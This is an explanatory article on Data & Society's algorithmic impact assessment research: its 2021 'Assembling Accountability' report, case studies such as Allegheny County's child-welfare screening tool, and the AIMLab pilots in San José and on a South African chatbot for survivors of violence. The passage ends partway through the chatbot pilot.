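# Data &amp; Society's Work on Algorithmic Impact Assessment: "Assembling Accountability" and the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab

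## The 2021 argument: impacts, harms and who must answer for them

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a process for documenting an algorithmic system, evaluating its likely effects, and deciding who is responsible for them. "Algorithmic system" here means software that scores, ranks, predicts or generates, together with the organisation and people that use it. Such systems may rank job applicants, for example, or score families reported to child protection services. AIAs borrow from older practices, above all the environmental impact assessment, which US law has required since 1970 for many projects that receive federal money.

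In 2021 Data & Society, an independent research institute in New York, published *Assembling Accountability*, a long study of algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) by Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh, Madeleine Clare Elish and Jacob Metcalf. All five came to the subject from the social sciences. They compared impact assessments in five other fields and identified ten components that any AIA would have to settle. They also wrote two conference papers together. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, March 2021) works out the theory in most detail. In 2023 the institute opened a lab to try such assessments in practice.

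The AIA was only a few years old in 2021. In 2017 the law scholar Andrew Selbst had suggested that public agencies, particularly police forces, should assess automated systems when they buy them, partly because the duty would push agencies to find out what their software does. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), writing for the AI Now Institute in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, then proposed a framework in which public agencies would hold a review open to the public before signing any contract. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, conceded that research had not yet shown whether AIAs would be an effective, or even a desirable, way to govern.

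### What an audit leaves out

An AIA has a broader scope than an audit. An auditor compares a system's performance with a benchmark set in advance, such as the developer's specification, a contract, an industry standard or a regulation, and judges whether the gap is acceptable. The auditor may work for the developer, may be an outsider hired by the developer and given access to the system's internals, or may be an independent outsider who sees only the system's outputs. People who assess impacts ask what would happen if the system were used, compared with what would happen otherwise, and assign someone responsibility for dealing with the impacts they identify.

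Benchmarks are limited by what Data & Society calls the specification dilemma. An algorithmic system can do harm when it fails to work as specified, and just as much when it works exactly as specified. Facial recognition does harm in both ways. Faulty matches have led to wrongful arrests, kept people out of their own apartment buildings and shut workers out of the platforms they earn a living on. An auditor can catch much of this, because unequal accuracy across demographic groups is an error. But software that recognised every face correctly would let the police identify everyone at a demonstration, and some people would stay at home as a result. Reducing errors does not prevent this harm and may make it worse.

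Audits also leave open who gets to act on the findings. "Assembling Accountability" draws on the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, who in 2007 defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In an AIA, the actor is whoever builds or runs the system. The clearest example of the relationship is in environmental assessment, where an energy company that wants to drill on federal land is the actor and the agency that grants permits is the forum. The agency can ask for changes to the plan or reject it.

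On this definition, a company that audits itself and publishes the results has not made itself accountable, because the people asking the questions belong to the same organisation as the people answering them, and nobody outside can compel a change. *Assembling Accountability* still expects technical auditing to make up most of any serious AIA, and objects only to calling it accountability when no outside forum exists. A follow-up paper, *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), describes a forum in which a government agency would require consultation with the people a system might affect, make developers fix harmful impacts that a change of design or use could fix, and publish parts of the documentation.

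There is some evidence, though, that embarrassment can partly substitute for a forum. The Gender Shades project, led by Joy Buolamwini, found that commercial facial recognition was least accurate on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later compared the products in that study with others it had not covered, and Metcalf and colleagues report that the previously audited products were significantly less biased. But embarrassment works on one company at a time, and only where somebody has investigated. Raji has argued that a general obligation to carry out full impact assessments would be more valuable.

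### From harms to impacts

Even when a forum exists, somebody has to decide what the actor answers for. The argument's central distinction, between harms and impacts, bears on that decision. A harm is an adverse consequence as a person experiences it. An impact is a defined, assessable stand-in for a harm. With hiring software, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly does not get the job. The harm can remain after the impact is removed. A developer could equalise the error rates and still have a system that turns down good applicants of both sexes because of, say, a gap in their work history.

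Institutions still need impacts as a stand-in for harms, since a regulator can't compare thousands of individual cases without a common measure. But Metcalf and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, and warn that organisations will settle on convenient metrics that are far removed from what people experience.

"Assembling Accountability" then argues that impacts and accountability are "co-constructed". People decide what counts as an impact and who must answer for it at the same time, and each decision shapes the other. The environmental statement for a single project may cover sediment in rivers, archaeological remains, traffic and lost habitat, which no single discipline would have grouped together. They became "environmental impacts" because a statute, and then decades of lawsuits and scholarship, made developers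 answer for them.

Something similar may already have happened with algorithms. Metcalf and colleagues point out that researchers' best metrics measure disparities between groups protected by US employment discrimination law, in part because companies want to limit their liability and agencies want to show that they comply. Harms outside that law have weaker metrics or none. This is probably the best support for co-construction in their paper, because it describes how existing liability affects what people measure, but they do not test it.

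### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Both the report and the March paper rely on one worked example. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a predictive model to help its staff respond to reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. The county began looking for a supplier in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The model calculates a risk score from linked public records, including those of mental health and criminal justice agencies, sometimes covering several generations of a family. A call screener weighs the score alongside their own judgement and either "screens in" the report, which triggers an investigation, or screens it out. The investigators do not see the score.

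Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) describes what the score measures in two ways. Its public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A more technical document (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes it as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The county's files record court orders, but not a good deal of the harm that children suffer. A reader of the web page would not notice that it describes harm when the score predicts court-ordered removal.

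Three groups examined the tool early on, and each asked a different question. *Nature* reported that in 2016 the county enlisted Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, to find out whether the software discriminated. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* (2018), Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues checked the model for measurable bias between demographic groups, aiming for predictions that are comparably accurate for each. This approach treats bias as a quantity that can be reduced by recalibrating the model. Data & Society classes the study as an audit by hired outsiders, which overstates the study's independence, since one of its authors, Vaithianathan, led the design of the tool.

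The commissioned ethicists asked whether using the tool would probably turn out better than the alternatives, including continuing without it. Dare and Gambrill's *Ethical Analysis* (2017) found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it predicted risk more accurately than existing practice. The county's published reply, Allegheny County DHS's *Ethical Analysis* (2019), quoted with approval their view that declining to use the most accurate predictor available would itself be ethically troubling. The ethicists' reasoning on racial bias depended on the assumption that a high score would mostly bring a family help rather than punishment.

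Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, talked to families for her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). Some avoided voluntary support from the county because asking for it would create another record that could later raise their score. This contradicts the ethicists' assumption. Eubanks also objected to what the model predicts. At the time, it forecast whether someone would refer the child again if the screener dismissed the report, and whether the child would go into foster care if the screener did not. Both forecasts describe what neighbours, officials and judges do. If those people have treated some families unfairly, the model will predict more of the same. Eubanks therefore located the worst racial bias in "the very way the model defines maltreatment".

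Adding up or averaging these results would make no sense. Suppose the statisticians succeed completely, so that a given score carries the same chance of removal for Black and white children. If officials have been quicker to remove Black children in similar circumstances, the model will reproduce that pattern, and Eubanks would still be right even though the audit succeeded. The ethicists' verdict depends heavily on accuracy, so any problem with using removal as the target affects their verdict too. Data & Society remarks that a reader of all three accounts could think they concerned different systems, and concludes that only a forum with recognised authority can decide how much each kind of evidence should count. It calls the county's process exemplary and does not blame the conflict on carelessness. Eubanks also thought the process close to a best case.

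"Assembling Accountability" does not separate two kinds of disagreement. Whether families avoid services because of the score is a factual question that a decent survey could largely answer. There is a much greater need for a forum to decide whether a child's removal by a court is an acceptable proxy for harm, because that depends on what the county ought to care about.

As of October 2026, the county's web page still described the tool as in use. The county introduced a second version in December 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Evaluations have continued, often with the same kind of measure. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, judged screening accuracy by how often investigations led to further action and how often children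 whose cases screeners had dismissed went two months without a new referral. Findings on race are still mixed. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that staff judgement offset part of the disparity in the algorithm's recommendations. *Incident 502*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found the tool led staff to screen in Black families at a higher rate and gave higher scores to households where a disabled person lived.

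There are better proxies for harm to children. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with a different child protection tool, in which the researchers linked child welfare files to statewide hospital records. When workers had access to the algorithm, children later had fewer hospital stays for conditions commonly associated with maltreatment, and the overall rate of investigation did not change. Hospital stays are still a proxy, but they measure injury to children much more directly than court orders do, and they depend less on the agency's own practices. They do not capture the harm that Eubanks found among families who stopped asking for help.

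### Is co-construction circular?

Harms exist whether or not anyone is accountable for them. A family that gives up on asking for support is worse off even if no agency ever counts it. Impacts, however, depend on accountability by definition, because Metcalf and colleagues define an impact as a stand-in that people use within an accountability relationship. By "co-construction" they do not mean that accountability creates harms, and they write that "constructed" is not the opposite of "real".

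"Assembling Accountability" describes a circular problem it calls the assessor's regress. Assessors use an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) to detect a system's harms. The AIA is adequate if it detects those harms, but checking that would require another AIA. According to the paper, further measurement cannot end the regress. It ends when a legitimate forum brings together the right kinds of expertise and agrees that the list of harms is complete enough.

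The regress looks less serious than the March paper makes it. It arises only if an AIA is the sole way to establish what the harms are, and the paper comes close to claiming this when it denies that anyone can "delimit harms" without the assessment process. The report of the same year instead advises identifying harms first and then working out how to measure impacts. The Allegheny case supports the report. Eubanks learned from talking to families that they were avoiding help, and she needed no AIA or forum to do so. What remains of co-construction is the claim that institutions can act on a harm only once someone has turned it into a category and made some party answer for it. That is more modest than "no impacts without accountability", but it is enough to support the practical advice to settle the measures and the responsibilities together and keep checking the measures against what people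 report.

### Can the parties agree?

The call for consensus is harder to defend. Metcalf and colleagues argue that a regulator cannot decide alone what an AIA must cover, because it lacks technical knowledge and contact with affected communities. A company cannot be trusted to judge its own thoroughness, and independent investigators have neither access nor power. The authors think these groups could do together what none of them can do alone. That is a good reason to hear from all of them, but not much reason to expect them to agree.

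In Allegheny County, a parent afraid of losing a child and an official afraid of missing a case of abuse worry about different errors. With any given tool, a lower threshold for investigating catches more abuse but also sends investigators to more families who have done nothing wrong. Talking might clear up some of the facts, but it would not remove this trade-off.

"Assembling Accountability" acknowledges that interests collide and says repeatedly that power shapes these processes. Data & Society even concedes that on highly controversial topics an assessment may never gain legitimacy while the public disagrees about whose interests matter. The report's own history also points away from consensus. In the United States, people who had lost the argument over an environmental assessment went to court, and the judges' rulings did much to define what counts as an adequate one.

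Perhaps "consensus" should mean agreement on procedure, that is, on who may speak, who decides and who can appeal. "Assembling Accountability" seems to intend this in places, as when it asks for consensus on how to arrange the ten components. People who will never agree on whether a county should score families might still accept a fair hearing on it. But a hearing needs a forum with the power to hold the losing side to the result. When the paper was written, no law required an AIA in Allegheny County, so no forum was responsible for weighing the three studies against each other.

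## The ten components and how each can fail

A forum is one of ten "constitutive components" that Data & Society finds in every established kind of impact assessment. "Assembling Accountability" derives the list by comparing what five kinds of assessment had to settle, using laws, regulations, sample reports and earlier scholarship. It covers these five because they address harms similar to algorithmic ones and because institutions likely to take part in AIAs already used them. It leaves out several others, including health and racial equity assessments.

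A fiscal impact assessment estimates how a building project will affect a town's budget. In 2016 the council of Menlo Park, California, had a consultancy work out whether taxes from a new development would cover the extra cost of police, fire services and schools. An environmental impact assessment covers a project's physical surroundings. In a human rights impact assessment, consultants usually study how a company's business affects people's rights. EU law requires a data protection impact assessment when handling personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Germany's public health authority carried one out in 2020 for its Covid contact-tracing app. US federal agencies must do a privacy impact assessment for new systems that collect personal information. One agency did so in 2013 for software that compared photos of visa and passport applicants with counterterrorism databases.

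Each component is a question that needs an answer, and the answer can be "nobody" or "never". Human rights assessments have no outside forum and fiscal assessments need not consult the public, but "Assembling Accountability" still has entries for these components. The claim that all ten components appear everywhere is therefore nearly true by definition, and the list works better as a checklist than as a finding. The 29 failure modes, which are typical ways of arranging a component so that accountability is lost, are more informative. "Assembling Accountability" takes them from cases and earlier research, but doesn't rank them or estimate how often each occurs. The table gives the failure mode that looks most serious for each component.

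| Component | Question it settles | Gravest failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | What law or norm gives the assessment authority? | The law is so vague that the industry regulates itself |
| Actors and forum | Who answers to whom? | The actor is its own forum |
| Catalyzing event | What triggers an assessment? | Exemptions let developers avoid it |
| Time frame | Does it come before or after launch, and how often? | It comes after the harm |
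| Public access | Who can read the findings and the evidence? | Too much stays secret for people to protect their interests |
| Public consultation | Whom must the assessors hear? | Consultation is a formality |
| Method | How do assessors collect and compare evidence? | Developers tick boxes without studying real effects |
| Assessors | Who does the work? | Assessors depend on the industry's goodwill |
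| Impacts | What do assessors measure? | The common measure leaves some harms out |
| Harms and redress | What can people do if the system harms them? | They have no way to report harms that the assessors missed |

### When nobody outside can say no

Failures of actor and forum do the most damage, because a good method or well-attended consultation achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. In "actor/forum collapse", the organisation that builds or runs the system also judges it. A company's internal ombudsman might in theory be independent enough to serve as a forum, but Data & Society thinks robust accountability needs an external one.

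A "toothless forum" is external but can't compel change. Newspapers and advocacy groups are often in this position, since a company they embarrass can wait for the attention to pass.

"Legal endogeneity" is harder to spot. The report takes the idea from Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh, who study how organisations respond to law. Suppose a law requires companies to show that their hiring software is fair but lets them decide how. The companies pay consultants to write a checklist, and the regulator accepts it because it has nothing better. After a few years, a completed checklist is what "fair" means in practice. The regulator may have plenty of power to impose fines, but it has let the companies decide what would deserve one.

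### Gas wells in Wyoming, Facebook in Myanmar

In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on 1,840 acres of federal land in northeastern Wyoming. Its application for a permit from the Bureau of Land Management triggered an assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act. Anadarko hired Big Horn Environmental Consultants, whose fieldworkers recorded the state of the air, soil and water and looked for threatened species and historic remains. The consultants then compared Anadarko's plan with a smaller one and with no drilling at all, rated the severity of each impact, and suggested ways to reduce it. The bureau published the study, invited public comments, and issued the permit.

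In 2018 Facebook was under pressure over its role in the violence in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. It hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), whose staff read documents, visited the country, and interviewed Facebook employees and about 60 other people whom Facebook might have affected or who had a stake in the matter. Facebook published the study, though no law required it to commission or publish one. BSR listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. One security risk was that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that incited violence. That describes a lapse in moderation, which is very different from what happened to people whom a mob drove out of their homes. According to Data & Society, BSR's report did not contain the word "refugee" or any synonym.

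In both cases, the company picked and paid the assessors, who did fieldwork, and the public could read the results. The cases differ in timing and forum. Big Horn reported before anyone drilled, while BSR reported after people had fled. The bureau could delay or refuse the permit, but Facebook itself decided which recommendations to follow. It followed some, including BSR's advice to publish a human rights policy, which it did in 2021, but nobody could have used the assessment to make it act if it had ignored them all.

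Still, the Wyoming case is weaker evidence than the report suggests. The bureau approved the wells, and Data & Society mentions no changes resulting from the study. The report also calls the study an environmental impact statement, but the document it cites is an "environmental assessment", the shorter kind that agencies use to decide whether they need a full statement. The citation lists the bureau itself as the author.

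### What environmental law leaves to the agency

The law behind the Wyoming assessment poses a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy it. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions and consider alternatives, but not to choose the less harmful one. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that an agency that has properly examined the damage may decide that other benefits outweigh it. The deciding agency is also responsible for the study, and since 2023 the statute has expressly allowed applicants to draft it under the agency's supervision. When the agency is also the builder, as the Army Corps of Engineers often is, it both proposes the project and judges the study of it. This looks a lot like actor/forum collapse in the field that *Assembling Accountability* treats as its clearest example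 of accountability.

Data & Society replies that the lawsuits which defined an adequate assessment also gave the process force. It cites the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which it says was halted after a court found the assessment inadequate. A judge did order a shutdown in July 2020, but an appeals court blocked the order and the oil kept flowing. "Assembling Accountability" also concedes that the courts have not reliably protected Black, Brown and Indigenous communities. It quotes the lawyer Luke Cole, who argued in 1992 that environmental law has succeeded rather than failed when polluting facilities end up in neighbourhoods where people of colour live.

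The reply became weaker in May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study, and not to overturn an approval over a flawed study unless a better one might have changed the agency's decision.

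Lawsuits can still delay a project and make documents public, and a developer may improve a plan to avoid being sued. But the bureau's power over Anadarko came from its control of federal land and from other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act, that limit what an agency may approve. That power did not come from the duty to carry out an assessment. Most algorithmic systems need no permit, so a legislature that required an assessment without also requiring a permit would get a study that nobody has to act on.

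### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government adopted a mandatory AIA in 2019. Officials answer an online questionnaire about a planned system, and the tool turns their answers into a risk score. In 2021 Data & Society repeated critics' complaint that yes-or-no self-reporting does not reveal how officials reach their answers or how they interpret a phrase like "public scrutiny". It concluded that the tool might help a department choose between vendors but could not serve as a forum. It also cited the Department of National Defence, which had decided that a hiring application did not need an AIA because the software did not make the "final" decision on a candidate.

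The Government of Canada has since dealt with that excuse, at least on paper. Its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the rule to internal matters such as hiring, and its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only support a decision.

The questionnaire has kept its form. In October 2025, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* listed 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 75. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, place the system in one of four levels. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the system's risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, but with enough mitigation it falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. At Level III, but not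 at Level II, the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision and the department's deputy head to approve the system.

Some of the scoring is hard to defend. Officials who do not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer when the question is about risk. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 75 mitigation points, so a department that earned no consultation points could still score 65, above the 60 it needs for the deduction.

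Canada does fairly well on other components. The trigger is clear, since departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch. They must publish the final results. For systems at Level II or above, they must also consult a qualified expert or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, though the expert may be a paid contractor or an official from another part of government.

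In Canada, the forum can block a Level IV system, which cannot operate without the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. But the Treasury Board is itself part of the government, and below Level IV the department approves its own system. People can use whatever appeals exist against a decision about them, but the directive gives them no procedure for contesting the assessment.

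### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Data & Society reviewed the European Commission's draft AI Act in 2021 and thought it was closer to industrial safety rules than to impact assessment. The final Act of 2024 added a fundamental rights impact assessment, which must be done before a system is first used. Article 27 requires it from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use high-risk systems to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

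The article sets the source of legitimacy, the actor, the trigger and the time frame. It also specifies much of what the assessment must cover, including which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they risk, and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs. The organisation must notify a market surveillance authority of the results, which gives the process an outside forum of sorts, although the authority does not have to approve the assessment before the system goes into use.

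The gaps are in the components that would involve people outside the organisation. The organisation assesses itself, and the article does not require it to consult anyone. The public gets at most a summary, which public bodies have to register. For redress, the organisation only has to describe its own arrangements for complaints.

None of this applies yet. An amending regulation moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). Some companies had wanted the requirement removed. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a commentary by a European non-profit law centre, explains that the final text keeps it and lets organisations refer to their data protection assessment for matters already covered there.

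### New York's hiring law as a test

New York City has had a related law, Local Law 144, in force for longer. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results online, and notify applicants. Because it is an audit rule, experience with it can test only some of the failure modes. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined the law's first months. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the 2021 report, and his Data & Society colleague Briana Vecchione took part in the study, so it is not a fully independent test of the report's ideas.

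The team trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, which tilts the results towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

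The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. This does not show that the other employers, about 95% of them in the case of audits, were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

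The audits that employers did publish showed few signs of bias. US regulators use a rule of thumb that compares groups' selection rates, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below it. Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools, but a posted audit that shows bias could help someone sue under other laws, so an employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market fall below 0.8. *Null Compliance* treats selective publication as a likely explanation, but its data cannot prove this, and the tools may really be that even-handed.

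The report's failure modes fit this law closely. Employers control the trigger and define their own compliance, much as Edelman and Talesh would expect. The forum is also weak, because the city's consumer and worker protection department can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day but must wait for complaints from applicants, who rarely know that a tool has scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The study is good evidence that a transparency rule fails when companies decide whether it covers them, but it can't show that a better-designed rule would have made hiring fairer, since nobody outside the companies knows how many employers use these tools or how biased the tools are.

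### Why the report offers no model

Data & Society does not tell legislators which arrangement of the ten components to adopt. The harms of a hiring tool differ from those of facial recognition, so the measures and the relevant experts differ too. "Assembling Accountability" also argues that what to measure becomes clear only as people work out who must answer to whom, which is its idea of co-construction. It adds that older kinds of assessment usually began with a mandate and a rough framework, which officials, scholars and litigants then filled in over many years. A template written in advance by a few experts would exclude the people who live with the systems.

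This is a fair account of how environmental assessment developed, but it leaves legislators with a problem. Leaving a component out of a bill is still a decision about it, and vagueness is among the first failures the report warns about. Companies will probably be the first to settle whatever the law leaves open, because they have the lawyers and know the systems. "Assembling Accountability" does not even specify whether public agencies and private firms should follow the same rules.

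Some components are better suited to slow growth than others. Methods and lists of impacts can improve with experience, so it would be a mistake to fix them in a statute. Gaps in the trigger, the forum's powers or public access are harder to close later, because companies that benefit from them have little reason to help. "Assembling Accountability" seems to agree when it discusses actual bills. It faults the Algorithmic Accountability Act, proposed in the US Congress in 2019, for letting companies decide whether to publish their assessments. The report would be more useful if it directly stated the minimum requirements that a legislator could draw from such criticisms: an outside body with the power to demand changes, a trigger that companies cannot avoid by interpreting it narrowly, and publication by default.

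## Three pilots with affected communities, 2023 to 2025

By 2023, lawmakers in the US Congress and several states had introduced bills that would require companies to assess their algorithmic systems. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the 2021 report, told Semafor that nobody knew how to do these assessments. He said technology companies would "get to grade their own homework" if the bills passed before anyone had tested a method.

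In May 2023, Data & Society opened the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) to develop methods for algorithmic impact assessment, with support from funders including the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. In its launch announcement, Data & Society (2023) promised to show that people could measure the effects of algorithmic systems. The lab would mainly produce methods rather than finished assessments. Data & Society also acknowledged that an assessment does not prevent harm by itself and can only document possible consequences as a starting point for debate.

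Tamara Kneese, a media scholar who had worked on green software at Intel, became project director in July 2023 (Data & Society, 2023). She joined Metcalf and Ranjit Singh, who had both co-written the 2021 report, and Meg Young, who specialises in participatory methods.

The lab adapted participatory action research, in which the people affected by a problem help investigate it and work out what should change. In each pilot, the lab found a partner that was developing or testing a system, held workshops with people the system might affect, and passed their concerns to the partner. The lab does not certify any system as safe. Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) explains that nobody can know everything a system may go on to do.

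### Cameras on a city car in San José

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, asked staff to find out whether software could help enforce a 72-hour limit on street parking. That December, staff began driving a car with cameras around one district in the south of the city. Four companies ran the footage through computer vision software, which picks out objects in images. The City of San José's *Example*, a description of the project written as a template for other governments, lists six targets: dumped rubbish, graffiti, potholes, parking violations, tent encampments, and vehicles that people live in.

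Officials used the same template to set out the risks. They thought that if the software made mistakes, potholes and rubbish might stay on the street for longer. They also considered that footage might be stolen, and that the software might mistake old cars in poorer areas for abandoned ones. They listed the transport department, the IT department and lawyers as the people to involve. They did not discuss what might happen to a person living in a van if the software correctly reported the van's location.

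*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents in AIMLab's assessment feared the city would use the system to penalise homeless people rather than help them find housing. Residents asked whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people to services. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which no change to the software could fix.

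The city's digital privacy office had brought in the lab so that community organisations could influence the scope of the pilot. The lab heard mainly from people working for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations representing homeless people. Data & Society's *Session 2 Run of Show*, a sample plan for a 90-minute session, gives an idea of the format. City staff explain the technology in five to seven minutes. Participants, who need no experience with technology, then have ten minutes for first reactions and 15 minutes each for their hopes, their concerns, and what they expect on matters such as who can see the data.

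In 2024, during the assessment, Todd Feathers reported on the front page of *The Guardian* that San José was training software to detect tents and lived-in vehicles. He described the project as the first of its kind in the country, and one advocacy group called it dystopian. City officials said they wanted to know where to send outreach teams. But the mayor, Matt Mahan, also said the city needed to locate all its lived-in vehicles "so that we can manage them", according to Government Technology's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps*.

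### What the city changed

Young and Kneese write that after the article the city stopped focusing on encampments and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety. City documents mostly support this account, but the two targets had different histories.

The city may never have tested software on tents. The *Government Technology* article described tents as something the pilot might look for soon. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary, *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the city's status report, released in April 2025, cited limited capacity and privacy concerns as the reasons for removing tents from the pilot.

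The companies tested their software on lived-in vehicles. It was 70% accurate for recreational vehicles in general, but only 12.5% accurate at telling which vehicles people lived in. By August 2024, the city's plans for a second phase no longer included detecting lived-in vehicles. Andrews (2024), in *San José applies AI to improve street safety*, described that phase as a search for road hazards such as illegal parking in bike lanes and large dumped objects.

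The city's rules for the footage also don't mention tents or lived-in vehicles. The April 2024 version of the City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* allows uses such as finding parking violations, abandoned vehicles, potholes and graffiti. The rules date from December 2023, so the omission may predate the newspaper article. They forbid active monitoring for law enforcement but let the police request stored footage.

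The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy*, a later press release dated 29 September 2025, seems to contradict this. It says, in the present tense, that the pilot uses technology trained to spot lived-in vehicles. But that sentence introduces the whole project, starting from its launch in 2023, and the release mentions only bike lanes and sidewalks when it describes the second phase. When the city released results from that phase, StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* covered potholes, dumping and debris. The press office probably reused an old description. Still, the evidence that the city stopped looking for lived-in vehicles is mostly that it stopped mentioning them, which is weaker than a published decision to stop.

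### How much credit the assessment deserves

Young and Kneese do not claim much credit. They say the *Guardian* article raised many of the same concerns as the residents and was better at getting the city to respond. The city had two other good reasons to drop lived-in vehicles. The software failed to recognise them, and the Toyota Mobility Foundation gave the city $260,000 for the second phase, which was about street safety.

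The lab has a better claim to have influenced what the city did next. Young and Kneese say that road safety emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment. But Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, a non-profit that supported the project, attributes the growing emphasis on bike lanes to feedback from surveys and public events. A city spokesperson quoted in Thorpe's *San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot* (2025) said much the same. The city had already named bike lanes as a target in August 2024, though, and the events Arias describes didn't begin until February 2025, so they can't explain the original change. The assessment or the grant might.

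The change helped people living in vehicles less than it might seem. In the autumn of 2024, city staff drove along every street and counted just over 900 oversized or apparently lived-in vehicles by hand. The Office of Mayor Matt Mahan's *San José to Launch Pilot Program Addressing Oversized and Lived-in Vehicles* (2024) announced 30 temporary tow-away zones, where the city would impound vehicles whose owners did not move them. The city was also expanding its supervised parking, with a new site for up to 85 vehicles. So the enforcement that residents feared went ahead without the software. Assessing the software alone could hardly have prevented it, because the threat came from the city's parking policy.

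Young and Kneese conclude that AIAs are "largely procedural" and rarely compel anyone to act. They advise future assessors to report directly to senior officials, hold some sessions in public, publish early findings, and work with journalists and advocacy groups. City staff had told them that a public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the *Guardian* article. They acknowledge that assessors often need a developer's cooperation to see a system at all, and that a developer may not cooperate with people who brief reporters about it.

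They also suggest treating a slower project as good in itself, because it gives staff time to reflect and hear from residents. That seems too generous, since a delay is useful if somebody uses it to change the system but otherwise mostly adds to the cost.

### A chatbot for survivors of violence in South Africa

Kwanele, a South African non-profit, helps survivors of gender-based violence report it and seek justice. It first advised people individually on WhatsApp, but could not do so for everyone or outside working hours. So it developed Zuzi, a web chatbot based on a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to answer questions about legal help, prosecutions and protection orders.

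AIMLab assessed Zuzi between November 2023 and February 2024 with Kwanele, the Mozilla Foundation and the University of Texas at Austin. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report*, the 27 participants included eight social workers and service providers, seven AI researchers and students, six survivors, two members of the police, two LGBTIAQ+ community members, and Kwanele staff. Kwanele invited people from its own community.

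They met for two two-hour workshops, using a method called scenario writing. In the first, they made up stories about "T", a character who experiences gender-based violence and turns to the chatbot. They imagined what T might ask, what a good reply would be, and what could go wrong if T got a different one. In the second, they tested Zuzi by inventing more characters and typing in questions that might expose problems. They also discussed how the chatbot should tell users about its limits.

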